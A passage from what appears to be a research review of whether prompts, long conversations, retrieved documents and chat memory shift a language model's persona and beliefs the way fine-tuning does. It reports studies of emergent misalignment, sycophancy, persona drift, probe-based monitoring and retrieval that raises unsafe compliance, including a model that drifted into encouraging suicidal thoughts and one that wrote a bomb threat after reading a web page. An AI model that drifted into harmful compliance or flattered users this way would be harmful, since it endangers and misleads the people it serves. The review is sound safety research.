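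In these experiments, only fine-tuning produced broad changes from harmless examples that don't point to a particular character, such as the old bird names. A fine-tuned character also carries over into new conversations, which an ordinary prompt can't achieve. Fine-tuning may be the only way to bring out some characters in models that resist prompts, but this is harder to establish. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed close to its default persona in these tests, and Berczi and colleagues had no fine-tuned version of it for comparison.

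There is no comparable example of a character that only context can bring out. The Voldemort system prompt had a stronger effect than training on facts, but a company could use context distillation to train a model on the answers it gives with that prompt.

The most worrying character for safety may be an assistant with no name or biography that gives dangerous advice in an ordinary, friendly tone. Fine-tuning brings it out easily. Harmless facts can't describe it, so a prompt would probably have to ask for it directly or show examples of it. The eight evil examples Li and colleagues used made models more harmful across a wide range of ordinary questions, although less so on average than fine-tuning on insecure code. A company can also spot such a prompt more easily than a list of someone's favourite composers.

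## Whether the change goes deeper than role-play

Premise 3 of the counter-argument is that the change goes deeper than role-play. The obvious objection is that a list of biographical facts amounts to a request to perform, so when GPT-4.1 reads facts about Hitler and gives his name as its own, it may only be playing a role. If so, what the model treats as true and how it usually behaves stay the same, and the character is gone in the next chat. Context could then produce the same sentences as fine-tuning without changing the model in the same way.

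### Playing a character and realising one

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes language models as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix lets people discuss what a model treats as true without settling whether it has a mind. Chalmers also distinguishes playing a role from realising it. An actor who plays a surgeon can name the instruments but can't perform surgery. A model that realised a character would have the character's quasi-beliefs and would use them in situations the script doesn't cover.

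This distinction doesn't necessarily make prompted characters shallow. Chalmers argues that the quasi-agent people talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, a character that lasts only one chat could still be a realised one.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues also treats prompted and trained characters alike, extending the Bayesian account of in-context learning to training. Before post-training, the language model allows for many possible assistants, some helpful and some rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence about which assistant is answering, and the context adds more evidence. On this account, a prompt with hundreds of examples of harmful compliance works because it is overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything.

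There is some evidence for this from inside the models. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona" feature in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the feature makes misaligned answers more common, and weakening it makes them less common. Fine-tuning seems to have drawn on a type of character the model had already learned.

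But Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only selects which character answers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a task the model favours and a harmful one, and cut the message off just before the result. The model completed the sentence with the outcome that led to the favoured task 88 per cent of the time, and with the other outcome 1 per cent of the time. Over many such messages, the version without post-training gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. The assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles the matter, but it suggests that training can change more than the choice of character.

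### Darwin and the aether

Physicists in Charles Darwin's day thought that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. A model playing Darwin will readily agree. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the role also makes the model process the claim internally more like a true statement.

They used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and the rest general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they wrote 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but which the person would probably have accepted, and 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics, which the person would have rejected. Both sets are false today, so a difference between them can't simply reflect the truth. The researchers brought out the personas in four ways:

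- A system prompt described the person's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 biographical facts in context, following the method of Berczi and colleagues, suggested the person without naming them.
- Persona SFT trained a LoRA on 300 answers in character.
- Open Character Training (OCT) trained the model to follow a short written account of the character's outlook, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

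For comparison, they also trained models on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment.

Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used a truth probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal vectors. To build it, they showed the model 800 true and 800 false statements and recorded its vector at the end of each. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, fitted to be high for true statements and low for false ones. They rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. If the raw averages were −2 and 3, for example, a raw score of −1 would become 0.2. The "lift" is how far the rescaled score of a false statement rises after training.

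They also adapted two behavioural tests from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). In the challenge test, they inserted a false claim as the model's previous reply and then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the model's next reply defended the claim. In the generalisation test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For a claim about the aether, they might ask what fills the space between the Sun and the Earth.

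### Two kinds of character training

These are the results for the three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Truth-probe result | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona SFT | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona SFT changed the model's manner far more than its apparent beliefs. The model gave the character's identity 98.4 per cent of the time, but it usually backed down when challenged on a claim people believed in the character's era. It often stayed in character as it backed down, like a Darwin who concedes that the aether may not exist. It defended true statements from the period 64.9 per cent of the time, so it wasn't giving way on everything.

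OCT went further, and the model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Its +0.124 is the change for era-believed statements minus the change for era-false ones, read at an earlier layer. The other two figures in the column are direct lifts, so they aren't quite comparable with it. At the later layer that the researchers used for emergent misalignment, the same kind of gap was +0.201 for OCT and within 0.04 of zero for persona SFT, so OCT still had a much larger effect when both were measured the same way.

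The change under emergent misalignment was the most surprising. After training on bad medical advice, the probe score rose by 0.29 for statements denying historical atrocities and by 0.27 for statements praising the people responsible, but by only 0.01 for ordinary false facts. When the researchers used the original model's probe instead of a new one, the rise for denial was 0.48. Narrow training had changed how the model represented claims about a quite different subject, even though only 6 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

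The headline figure of +0.28 covers only those two categories, which moved the most; the average over all 13 was about 0.11. The behavioural rates for emergent misalignment pool all 13 categories, including harmless falsehoods such as Paris being the capital of Germany, which the model also defended at high rates. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that this test picks up a general rigidity rather than anything specific to misaligned claims.

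They also checked whether the amount of training explained the difference by training a model on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, using the same recipe as for the medical advice. The Lovelace model defended its claims 3.3 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 25.8 per cent of the time, against 45.8 and 90.8 per cent for the misaligned model. The truth lift was 0.17 for the Lovelace model and 0.44 for the misaligned one. More data changed the probe result somewhat but did not make the model more committed to its claims.

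Persona SFT changes the weights but is still shallow, like prompting, so a change to the weights isn't always deeper than a change made through context. For the argument about closed services, this means that showing a prompted character is shallow doesn't show that context is weaker than fine-tuning in general. It also means that evidence that context resembles a small amount of fine-tuning isn't necessarily alarming, if that fine-tuning consists of a few hundred answers in character.

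### Thirty-two facts on another scale

Sturgeon and colleagues report the effect of context on Llama mainly as a "protection gap" in raw probe scores. After 32 biographical facts, this gap was +0.46 at the later layer. This figure and the +0.28 for emergent misalignment use different units and measure different things, so they don't show that the facts had the larger effect.

At the earlier layer, for which the researchers give the details, the facts lowered the average score of era-believed statements by 0.50 and of era-false statements by 1.38, a protection gap of 0.88. The character's false beliefs fell less than other falsehoods, but they did not move towards the truth. Much of the gap didn't depend on the particular person, since facts about a mixture of the other personas produced a gap of 0.67, and unrelated facts in an encyclopaedic style produced one of about 0.33.

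A fairer comparison, available for Qwen 3 8B, uses one unmodified probe and rescaled scores for all four methods. The gap was 0.033 for facts in context, 0.033 for the system prompt, 0.089 for persona SFT and 0.050 for OCT. The two text-based methods had the smallest effect, as expected. Persona SFT had a larger effect than OCT, but retraining the probe on each model reversed that order. The ranking of the two kinds of training therefore depends on the choice of probe, at least in this smaller model.

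The facts also often failed to make the model adopt the persona. With 32 facts, Llama took on the persona's identity in only 50.4 per cent of answers. The rate was 80 to 100 per cent for some famous people and zero for some obscure ones. The average effect of context therefore includes personas that the model hardly adopted.

### Facts that survive an argument

Experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that the form of the training data is an important difference. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept false facts, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For the prompted version, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. For the trained version, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true.

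The prompted and trained versions both used the false fact in practical tasks and in estimates only indirectly related to it. When another model argued against the fact over four turns, the prompted version often abandoned it, while the trained version usually maintained it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Training was less successful with blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

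Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona SFT points the model to a character it already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes its outlook more generally. A similar difference may explain why invented documents work so well. A model can attribute an answer about the aether to Darwin without changing anything else, but a textbook passage has no such character to attribute the claim to. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the amount of data could also matter, since 40,000 documents contain far more than 300 answers.

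Training can deepen the effect that facts in a prompt have on a model. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each document's fact before it in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag without further training. On simple questions, their measure of how often the model acted as if it believed such a fact rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts.

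Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a middle layer's vector into the words it points towards. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while it processed a false fact from the prompt. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as they were for a true fact. The trained model still gave way when challenged more often than models trained on documents about one particular fact, so the new habit was not fully ingrained. But Sutradhar and Roger show that how deeply context affects a model depends partly on how the developer has trained it to treat what it reads.

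### What the probes may be reading

Text alone can reverse a probe's reading in some conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to yes-or-no answers in Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version. They included examples where the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that the probes wouldn't just track which answer the model was about to give.

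They then replayed a conversation about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on these questions had fallen from 77.8 per cent to zero, though its accuracy on general factual questions was still 95 per cent. In another script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the probe's reading flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories had a much smaller effect.

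This doesn't necessarily contradict Sturgeon and colleagues. Their biographical facts avoided naming the person and didn't argue for the aether, whereas the chakra conversation contained repeated claims about the subject of the questions. The disagreement over interpretation is harder to resolve. Lampinen and colleagues regard the flips as role-play, largely because the reading changes with the role, while Sturgeon and colleagues treat a shift on a similar probe as a sign of something deeper than role-play.

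A novelist can write a character who thinks that water boils at 50°C while knowing the right answer. If a language model works similarly, its vectors may contain both the fact and the character's opinion, and a probe might detect either. Sturgeon and colleagues checked for this and found that the direction separating era-believed from era-false statements was almost exactly at right angles to their truth direction, so their probe wasn't simply detecting what the character would endorse. It could still be responding to how plausible or coherent a statement sounds. The probe scores had some connection with behaviour. Persona SFT models defended about 7 per cent of claims with low scores (one standard deviation below average) and 27 per cent of those with high scores.

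These results also have technical limitations. The researchers used the original probe on prompted models and used retrained probes on fine-tuned ones, because training can rotate the direction that represents truth. They trained the original probe on bare statements but applied it to statements in chat format. On Llama, this worked well at the later layer but no better than chance around the earlier one, the layer that the raw gap of 0.88 comes from. Every context was also short, so the experiments don't show how playing a character might affect the model over hundreds of turns.

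A more basic problem is that false beliefs differ from bad values. A poisoner needs accurate beliefs about chemistry, and a model could pass a truth probe while giving cruel advice. The Personascope measurements of conduct therefore bear on premise 3 more directly than truth probes do. Those measurements hardly changed when GPT-4.1 read biographical facts.

### When the character can send email

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gives a reason to think the depth of the change hardly matters for safety. If a model can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real effects. A user tricked into sending money is harmed even if the system was only playing a role.

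The work on implanted facts supports this. Prompted models used false facts in practical tasks even though they often gave them up in an argument. If a model puts the wrong temperature in a smart oven's software, the cake burns even if the model would have corrected the figure when questioned. An agent working alone may act on false facts many times before anyone questions it.

Depth matters because it affects how easily a company can detect and correct the problem. Challenging a model's claims might expose a character that backs down, as the persona SFT models usually did, but would be less useful against one that defends them. A shallow character may also be less consistent over a long task, since persona SFT models reasoned from their false claims only about a third of the time. And if a model still represents its own statement as false, a monitor with access to its internal vectors might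 detect the mismatch. The company that runs a closed service has that access, but the flips that Lampinen and colleagues found suggest that a probe fitted to short prompts could fail partway through a conversation.

How deep the change goes seems to matter little for the harm a single action can do, but it probably affects the chance of stopping the next one. A company can't rely on the change being shallow unless something challenges the model before it acts.

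## Shifts during long conversations and reading

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose the text, such as the facts about Hitler and the eight evil answers. Premise 4 concerns text that nobody chose for its effect on the model. A user may argue with a chatbot for an hour, upload a book or ask for a web search without wanting to change the chatbot's character.

### Ten rounds of argument and a long book

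In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it an activity that filled its context, and then asked the question again. In two of the four activities, another model tried to change its answer. In debates, the two models argued opposite sides, with no assigned technique. In persuasion, the other model used one assigned technique, such as offering relevant facts or appealing to empathy, for up to ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, requests that one model accepted and the other refused.

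In the other two activities, no one tried to persuade the model. It either read political texts of up to 80,000 words, half of them conservative and half progressive, or researched the same topics on the web itself. It then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control and abortion.

Geng and colleagues measured a model's beliefs by asking it to choose between two opposing statements and by giving it tasks in which its choice of tool or action implied a view. For example, a model that favours veganism might pick a vegan restaurant. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of stated views that changed, and the second is the percentage of tool choices that changed. The persuasion figures are for the technique of offering facts.

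| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
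| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Stated views and tool choices often changed by different amounts. GPT-5 changed what it said more than what it did, while Claude changed its actions more in debates. Under persuasion, stated views moved in the first few rounds and then levelled off, but tool choices kept shifting. Someone who checked only what the model said would have underestimated the effect of a long conversation on an agent.

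The effect of reading length depended on the text. With two conservative books, longer extracts (from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens) generally changed more answers. With two progressive books, a model's views either shifted early or hardly moved. Most of the models already leaned progressive, so they had more room to shift in a conservative direction. Research had less effect on stated views, probably because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books, partly for copyright reasons.

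These percentages count answers that changed in any direction. Grok 4's stated views moved a net 2.2 points to the right after conservative reading and 15.2 points to the left after progressive reading. Both are well below 27.2, so many of the changes seem to have cancelled out. The main results also don't subtract the answers that an inconsistent model would change if it were simply asked twice.

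Geng and colleagues ran a smaller test on three conservative texts to find out which part of the reading mattered. Grok 4 changed its answer 90 per cent of the time after the full text. Masking up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to the question left the figure between 83 and 90 per cent. They conclude that the shift comes from the broader framing of the text rather than from specific information. But the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 77 per cent of answers, which suggests that specific information can also produce most of the shift. Grok's answers to these questions may also have been unstable regardless of what it read. Testing an unrelated text of the same length would have helped to settle this.

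### Three reasons for a changed answer

Even a reliable shift can have at least three explanations. The model may have reasonably updated its view in response to a good argument. It may be agreeing with the user regardless of whether the user is right. Or its character may have changed, in which case it should also answer differently on subjects that have not come up. Only a change in character would support the argument about closed services.

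The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts when researchers vary the experiment.

| Variation | Reasonable update | Agreement with the user | Change of character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same argument, but not presented as the user's view | Shift remains | Shift shrinks | Shift probably remains |
| User states a view without any argument | Little shift | Shift remains | Little shift |
| Question on an unrelated subject | Little shift | Little shift | Shift remains |

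Geng and colleagues asked the same question before and after, so their design can't distinguish the first explanation from the third. Some details favour a reasonable update, at least for GPT-5. Offering facts changed more of its stated views than any other technique (the other four changed 61 to 66 per cent). Claude also often refused the safety queries and tended to persuade its partner that they were harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes were probably towards greater caution, which a safety team might welcome.

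Several newer studies distinguish updating on evidence from agreeing with the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models multiple-choice questions and a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. They kept the claim the same and varied who made it. The models followed a user's unsupported claim more often than a neutral third party's, but they followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert, far more often than either. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

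The models were then told either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, so the models didn't seem to be flattering a user they expected to read the answer. However, both versions also told the model that its score depended only on being correct, and the questions had factual answers. A user's politics or feelings could still matter more. Training could also have left a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

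*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of pressure and evidence separately in four small open models. After a correct answer, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. After a wrong answer, the model received a reference note that supported the right one. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5 per cent of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7 per cent of its wrong ones with the note. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, it corrected only 53.9 per cent. All four models gave the evidence less weight when it came from the user, which wouldn't be expected if they were simply flattering the user.

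In a third design, *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires given the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model gives a claim a 20 per cent chance and rates some evidence as three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43 per cent. If the model reports 70 per cent when the user believes the claim, the evidence doesn't account for the extra 27 points. This tests whether the model is consistent with its own estimates, which may be poor.

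*Framing the Narrative* (2026) studies political views by keeping the question the same and varying the political associations of its wording, its assumptions or the user's biography. A user's biography gives a model little reason to change its position on gun control, so a shift towards the user's apparent side would be hard to justify. *BeliefShift* (2026) makes a similar distinction for long conversations and separately tests for revisions that rest on evidence.

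Developers may find it difficult to reduce a model's agreement with users without also reducing reasonable updates. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet, and half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task, the rate at which it gave in fell by 32.9 points, but its rate of justified corrections also fell by about 50 points. Training for both resistance to pressure and justified correction helped, though not in every case.

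### Conversations that draw the assistant out of character

Researchers have to look beyond the topic of a conversation to detect a change of character. Lu and colleagues found the main axis separating the default assistant from other roles, then tracked three open models along it during conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas (coding, writing, emotional support and philosophical discussion of AI).

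Writing help and coding both kept the models in their default persona. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three models well towards the other end of the axis, whichever model played the user. Before the largest departures, one simulated user described hands that shook so badly in a pottery class that the user couldn't go on, and others pressed the model to say what its existence felt like. These messages weren't necessarily attempts to manipulate the model.

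Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The simplest version of the Bayesian account would instead predict that the effects of successive messages add up. If the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said, as it seemed to here, a practical question might bring the assistant back, although the latest message also reflects how the conversation has gone so far.

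Drift along the axis isn't harmful in itself. To test whether it is linked to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues asked a model to play one of the 275 roles and answer an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies near that end very rarely led to harmful answers. The role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but the model complied more often as the demon.

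This is better evidence of a change of character than a changed opinion about abortion, because the harmful request had nothing to do with the first question. But the researchers assigned the roles openly, so the correlation doesn't show how often an emotional conversation leads to harm. There are only case studies of that. In one, a simulated user in distress talked to Llama 3.3 70B, which gradually left the assistant's range and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Replaying the conversation while keeping the model's internal activity within a normal range along the axis reduced the harm. Even a rare failure like this would be serious for a service with millions of users.

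### Fifty-seven coding sessions

Lu and colleagues studied models that are now fairly old, and they used simulated users. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 57 real work sessions, mostly programming, that 29 people had donated from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied sessions at several points, told each copy to set the task aside, and asked it a question, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual manner of an assistant.

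A model typically replied that it had no preferences after filler, but might answer "Python" after real work. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one long session and found a difference of at least 0.30 points in 17 of them. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 showed a difference of 1.20 points, GPT-6 showed almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between, so newer models are not necessarily steadier.

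Length can't explain the change, because both versions in the filler control were equally long. Two other controls, shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects, had a similar effect, so the change doesn't depend on the particular history of the work. It was also present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Like the result about the latest message, this doesn't look like a persona that slowly strengthens over thousands of steps. Compaction, in which the agent replaces older parts of the session with a summary, made almost no difference on average.

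This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Lu and colleagues that coding keeps a model in its default persona, because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded internal activity while the models worked, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions and judged the tone of the answers. On questions about identity, the models in the coding sessions still answered almost entirely as the assistant. Naming a favourite language is a change of manner that many people would consider harmless.

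The size of the effect is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5 showed an average gap of only 0.165 points across all 57 sessions. Ding and colleagues used five models as judges, whose scores didn't even agree on the gap's direction, though they did agree on which models drifted more than others. The 23 models all read a session written by Claude, so some of them may have been copying another model's style.

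Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate either a copy of themselves or a different model for 20 turns. When debating a copy, each model settled into its own recognisable way of talking, even when the researchers assigned no sides. Models paired with a different model moved towards their partner's style, but to varying degrees. Other models shifted strongly towards Claude Haiku's style, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partner's. Some shifts in a debate between two models may therefore have little to do with the arguments.

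### Harmless documents and harmful requests

Many services use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and places the most relevant passages in the context before the model answers. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether models remain as safe when they read only harmless documents. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia.

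Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers when given retrieved paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent. In about 95 per cent of cases, none of the retrieved paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and the rate in those cases was still 7.9 per cent. With safe paragraphs, GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6 to 11.4 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 0.3 to 0.7. Models sometimes misused harmless information, as when one used a text about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. They also sometimes added harmful details that weren't in the documents.

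A single paragraph could be enough to change a model's behaviour. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found the same for agents that look things up, and that more accurate retrieval made little difference. But An and colleagues changed the instructions along with the documents, telling the model to answer from the text provided. Their comparison with no context therefore measures the combined effect of the documents, the added length and a new task.

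Two studies from 2026 separate some of these effects. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models were most harmful when the documents included the answer. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models produced harmful responses at or below their rate without documents, a fourth rose slightly above its rate, and Qwen-2.5-7B rose clearly. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents didn't contain the requested information and then supplied it from its own knowledge.

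Random documents produced the safest behaviour in every model, so added length alone can't explain the increase in unsafe behaviour. However, many of the models refused because the documents didn't cover the question, not because of the request itself, so this control doesn't show that random text made them more careful.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that relevant text had a broader effect in eight open models. They scored answers to harmful requests from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without a web page, 1.72 with irrelevant pages and 2.66 when the model fetched a relevant one. Even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised the average to 2.25. One model refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote it after reading a page on how fire wardens should respond to an emergency.

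These warnings make the three-way distinction easier to apply. A model that becomes more willing after reading a warning isn't reasonably updating on what it read, and the user hasn't expressed an opinion for it to agree with. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page activates what the model already knows about the subject, whatever the page recommends. The average fell to 2.44 when the model fetched the page before it saw the harmful request, perhaps because it hadn't yet started on the request.

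Neither explanation requires a change of character. The model may still be the helpful assistant and be treating the request as a reading exercise. To find out whether its character has changed, researchers would have to leave the documents in the context and ask about something else, as Ding and colleagues did with their coding sessions. None of the main comparisons in these document studies included such a test.

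Irrelevant text can change a model's behavior. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to agents' tasks, including random tokens and unrelated prose. Some models then refused more harmful requests and others refused fewer. Results from a control of a few pages may therefore not apply to a context the length of several books.

The published evidence on documents is more limited for closed services. Nawal and colleagues found that warning pages had a much smaller effect on most of the closed models they tested than on the open ones. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They ask researchers with internal access to run the tests and publish the results.

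## Stored memory that carries earlier conversations forward

The shifts in the previous section lasted no longer than one conversation. The librarian's six pairs, for example, had no effect outside the chat that contained them. This has been one of the clearest differences between context and fine-tuning, but memory features weaken it. The main chat services now save notes about what a user has said and add them to the context of later chats, so the same text can influence a model for months without changing its weights.

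### From a conversation to a saved note

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system into extraction, retrieval and formatting. In extraction, a model reads a conversation and writes short statements about the user. Suppose the librarian mentions that her readers respond best to short, friendly texts. The system might save the line "Prefers overdue notices as short, friendly text messages". When she opens a new chat, retrieval picks out the statements that seem relevant, and formatting puts them into the context, often as a bulleted list. The model then writes a friendly notice without seeing the six pairs.

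The simplest systems put everything stored about the user into the prompt, without selecting from it. Pulipaka and colleagues write this prompt as p = [M ‖ q], where M is the stored text, q is the new question, and the bars mean that one text follows the other. People who have extracted system prompts from commercial assistants report that the assistants usually work this way, with a fixed set of memories at the start of each chat.

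### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of facts, most of which users had explicitly asked it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system the company introduced in June 2026, in which a background process combines information from many past chats and keeps it up to date. After a trip, for example, the process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense. Memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

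Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may omit details that the model can still use. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the memory, the original chat and every other source that contains the fact. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

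Claude's memory is easier to inspect. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, describes a set of short text files, sorted by topic, that users can read, edit or delete. Claude adds to these files during a chat and also uses them in Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories from it, but users can delete memories one by one or all at once.

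Google describes a similar setting, on by default, that lets Gemini remember key details and preferences from past chats. Users can switch it off, delete past chats and add facts of their own. Google's *Make the switch* explains how to bring memories from another company's chatbot by asking it for a summary of the user's preferences and pasting that into Gemini. With permission, Gemini can also use Gmail, Photos and search history.

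Claude's memory is also on by default for individual customers, so many people start a new chat with text from old ones already in the context.

### Questions chosen to make memory fail

PersistBench, by Pulipaka and colleagues, tests for two faults. Leakage occurs when a memory about one subject affects an answer on another subject where it is irrelevant. Sycophancy occurs when the model goes along with a stored belief although the question calls for an objective answer. The test has 200 samples for each fault and 100 in which the model needs its memory to answer well. Each sample pairs a question with 4 to 16 invented memories. The figures below are failure rates in per cent for four of the 18 models and for the median model.

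| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 59 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 88 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 87.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100 | 4 |
| Median of 18 models | 53 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

(The paper's abstract gives the median for sycophancy as 97 per cent.)

The researchers searched for samples that cause failures, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote memories and questions and then varied them. Three other models answered, a judge model scored how badly they failed, and the search concentrated on the variants with the worst results. The researchers then tried the best candidates on further models and had people remove unnatural ones. This left 200 of 875 candidates for leakage and 200 of 660 for sycophancy.

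The scoring also raises the rates for leakage and sycophancy. Each model answered these questions three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail the sample. If each answer had an independent 22 per cent chance of being bad, 53 per cent of samples would fail.

Pulipaka and colleagues argue that the sycophancy samples are realistic enough to approximate the risk in deployment. In a check on five models, the later filtering raised sycophancy by less than 3 points and leakage by 15. But even the unfiltered samples were the product of a search for failures. The result shows that nearly all these models can fail on plausible questions of this kind, but not how often people ask them.

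The controls are better evidence that memory causes the faults. When the researchers paired each leakage question with memories from a different sample, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former rate. Removing the memories also reduced sycophancy substantially.

A service could retrieve only memories that closely match the question. With a strict enough threshold, average leakage fell from 50 per cent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 per cent. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent, so the threshold in effect switched memory off.

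### Personal details where they don't belong

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with and without memory for irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetitive answers, using 1,700 questions based on long dialogues with 20 users. Every memory system lowered the overall score, by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent relative to the same model without memory. On questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed, GPT-4o-mini's score for avoiding needless personalisation fell from 99.9 without memory to between 38 and 78 with it.

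This happened partly because the systems kept retrieving memories even when none was relevant. On average, the models also gave each memory token more than twice as much attention as each token of the user's question. More elaborate systems that build a profile of the user tended to do worse than simple retrieval. Hu and colleagues don't show that the extra attention causes the bad answers, but the finding fits the idea that models treat a saved fact as something to use.

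### Two weeks of real conversations

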